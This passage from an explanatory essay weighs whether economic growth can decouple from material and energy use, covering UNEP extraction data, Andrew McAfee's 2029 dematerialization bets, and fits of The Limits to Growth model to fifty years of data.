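- **If nothing else can do the work of materials**, their share rises toward 100 percent and growth fades to nothing.

So flat energy use alone doesn't show that the economy must stop growing, but it does mean that growth has to come from goods that need almost no extra energy. Nobody knows how much more of those goods people will want.

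### Has growth decoupled from materials?

So far, the world as a whole has seen only relative decoupling, in which material use grows more slowly than the economy. Under absolute decoupling, material use would fall while the economy grew.

According to UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, the world extracted 30 billion tons of materials in 1970 and about 106.6 billion in 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly based on modeling. These materials include crops, wood, fossil fuels, metal ores, and building materials such as sand. Extraction grew by 2.3 percent a year, the same rate at which energy use grows in Murphy's calculation.

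| | 1970 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials extracted (billion tons) | 30 | 106.6 | 3.6 times |
| Population (billions) | 3.7 | 8.1 | 2.2 times |
| World output (trillion 2014 dollars) | 18 | 93 | 5.2 times |
| Materials per dollar of output (kilograms) | 1.67 | 1.15 | −31% |

Output grew by 3 percent a year, while materials per dollar of output fell by about 0.7 percent a year. If output kept growing at that pace, materials per dollar would have to fall more than four times as fast for material use to stop growing. UNEP expects material use to rise by 60 percent between 2020 and 2060 if policies don't change. That is about 1.2 percent a year, half the rate since 1970.

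Rich countries' material footprint, which counts the raw materials used anywhere in the world to supply what they consume, has not grown since the financial crisis of 2008–09. But these countries still use six times as much material per person as low-income countries do.

In *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (March 2026), Requena-i-Mora and Brockington found that material use seemed to fall as the economy grew in 25 of 105 countries between 1970 and 2022. They doubt that these declines will last. When they compared all the countries together, they found no income level at which material use starts to fall, and when they extended Britain's record back to 1875, its recent fall looked like a temporary dip.

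The comparison of countries is good evidence that getting rich doesn't automatically reduce material use. The British record is weaker evidence, because a real turning point in the 2000s would also look small against more than a century of growth. It will take more years of data to tell a lasting fall from a dip.

Shifting to services doesn't seem to be an easy way to reduce resource use, either. In *Dematerialization Through Services*, Fix (2019) found that countries with larger service sectors burn more fossil fuel per person. These countries are also richer, so the finding doesn't show that services cause the extra fuel use, but it does show that a shift to services hasn't been enough to reduce it.

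### McAfee's bets for 2029

Andrew McAfee of MIT argues in *More from Less* (2019) that the United States has already started to use less material. In *Pessimism dematerialized*, published in strategy+business, he calls the change "broad and often deep absolute dematerialization", though he thinks China and India probably haven't reached that point. His explanation is close to Simon's. Materials cost money, so companies in competitive markets try to use less of them, and computers have made that much easier.

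In the 2025 paper *Is America dematerializing?*, Iddo Wernick of Rockefeller University tested the claim on 100 commodities. Between 1970 and 2020, American use of 41 of them fell, including iron ore. Use of another 51, including oil, cement, beef and paper, grew more slowly than the economy, and use of the remaining eight, including chicken and titanium, grew faster. Human Progress highlighted Wernick's phrase "relative dematerialization", which is more modest than McAfee's description.

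Some of the decline may reflect material use that moved abroad. Wernick notes that Americans now get most of their lithium and rare earths in imported products, so counting the raw materials that American factories buy misses them. Gierlinger and Krausmann (2011), in *The Physical Economy of the United States of America*, measured total material use by weight over 135 years and found an 18-fold increase, with no leveling off after 1970. Their study was published too early to cover much of the period after the financial crisis, when Americans built much less. *The role of socio-economic material stocks for natural resource use* estimates that the weight of the country's buildings, roads and machines would stay near its 2017 level of 103 billion tons if construction continued at that lower pace, but would reach 148 billion by 2100 if construction returned to its earlier pace.

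McAfee put up $100,000 to back his view and offered 14 predictions, which the Long Now Foundation's *Andrew McAfee Bets on More From Less* lists. He expects the United States to use less energy, cropland, fertilizer, irrigation water, timber, paper and metal in 2029 than in 2019, and to emit less carbon dioxide. According to Marginal Revolution's *Andrew McAfee Places His Bets!* (2019), the carbon dioxide prediction counts emissions that have moved offshore, and the paper prediction compares five-year totals so that one unusual year can't decide it.

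With three years to go, he is ahead on some predictions and behind on others:

- **Energy:** American use was a few percent lower in 2024 than in 2019.
- **Carbon dioxide:** emissions from burning fuel inside the country fell by about 7 percent between 2019 and 2024. Figures that include imported goods take longer to appear.
- **Copper:** the Geological Survey's figures imply that the country used more than 2 million tons in 2025, compared with about 1.8 million in 2019. Companies were importing extra copper ahead of expected tariffs, so some of it may still be in warehouses. Bank of America's *Industrial demand heavy on metals* says that American copper demand had declined modestly over 15 years but expects it to grow by nearly 2 percent in 2026.
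- **Affordability:** McAfee also predicted that these metals would become more affordable for the average person in the world. Income per person rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Nickel rose by only 9 percent, so he is ahead on nickel. But copper rose by 65 percent, tin by 83 percent and gold by almost 150 percent.

High prices could help McAfee win the predictions about quantity, because they make companies use less, so the bets don't test quite the same thing as the 1980 bet. Even if he won all of them, that would show only that one rich country, the United States, can reduce its use of materials for ten years.

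### Testing *The Limits to Growth*

The computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* predicted that growth would end within about a century, so half a century of data should be some test of it. Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, made the best-known comparison in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* in 2021. She compared ten measures, including population, food per person, industrial output and pollution, with four of the model's scenarios:

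| Scenario | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Resources become too expensive to extract, and output and population collapse |
| Twice the resources | Growth lasts longer, and pollution causes the collapse |
| Comprehensive technology | Innovation prevents a collapse, but growth stops and output declines |
| Stabilized world | People choose smaller families and limit industrial output, and living standards hold up |

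The data fitted "twice the resources" and "comprehensive technology" best and "stabilized world" worst. In both of the best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within a decade or two. One of them doesn't end in collapse, though some news reports treated the result as confirmation that collapse was on schedule. The four scenarios differ little before about 2020, and Herrington's data ended around then. Almost any model in which the world economy grew from 1970 to 2020 would have fitted reasonably well.

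In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. Their version still collapses, with higher peaks that come a few years later, but the cause is a shortage of resources, whereas in Herrington's "twice the resources" scenario it is pollution. Growth ends for different reasons in two fits of one model to similar data, which suggests that we can't yet tell the reason from the data.

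The timing depends heavily on an assumption about mining. The model treats all nonrenewable resources as a single stock, which would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Extracting them takes 5 percent of industry's capital while at least 60 percent of the stock remains. The share rises to 10 percent when half is left and to 50 percent when 30 percent is left. As long as the world is on the flat part of this curve, nobody can use past data to check whether the steep part is right.

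In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticized the model's forerunner more broadly, in an article subtitled "Measurement without Data". He objected that its equations had little basis in evidence and left out how prices and technology respond to scarcity. The history of copper supports him on resources, since reserves grew and better technology largely made up for poorer ore. That history doesn't settle the question for pollution, which has no price that rises as it gets worse.

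In the original "business as usual" run, industrial output per person peaks early in this century. Actual industrial output per person was still rising in 2025, so the run put the peak too early. The later versions put it in the 2020s or 2030s, so it will soon be possible to test them much more rigorously than Herrington could.

### Which argument applies when?

How soon growth would reach physical limits depends on its rate. The next table starts from the roughly 19 terawatts the world uses today and shows how many years of steady growth it would take to boil the oceans with non-solar energy. The last column shows how long the economy could grow before it equaled one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

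| Growth per year | Energy use boils the oceans | One world economy per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,900 years | 32,000 years |
| 1% | 940 years | 16,000 years |
| 2% | 470 years | 8,100 years |
| 3% | 320 years | 5,500 years |

Simon's argument is the useful one for the next few decades. Waste heat will be negligible over that period, and Murphy's and Karnofsky's arithmetic gives no reason to expect shortages of copper or wheat by 2050. Ehrlich made the mistake of drawing near-term conclusions from long-run limits when he went from 900 years of population growth to the next nine. Climate damage is the exception, because it is already happening and could slow growth long before waste heat matters.

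Murphy's argument applies over several centuries. Energy use on Earth has to level off, and 200 years of falling prices are no evidence that it won't. Whether the economy levels off too depends on what people want to buy once they have enough food, fuel and metal. Economic growth may slow for other reasons first. In Cato Unbound, Kallis cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who sees slower growth in rich countries as a result of success, because people have fewer children and spend more on services.

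Even a purely immaterial economy would have to become unimaginably valuable to keep growing by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. But an economy can keep growing even as its growth rate falls toward zero. Murphy gives the example of an economy that grows by 5 percent this year and then adds the same amount every year. After a century it is about six times as large and is growing by less than 1 percent a year. He thinks this would be too slow to sustain a financial system built on loans and interest. Simon's belief that growth has no limit could still be true of this kind of growth, because a total that rises by the same amount every year eventually passes any level.
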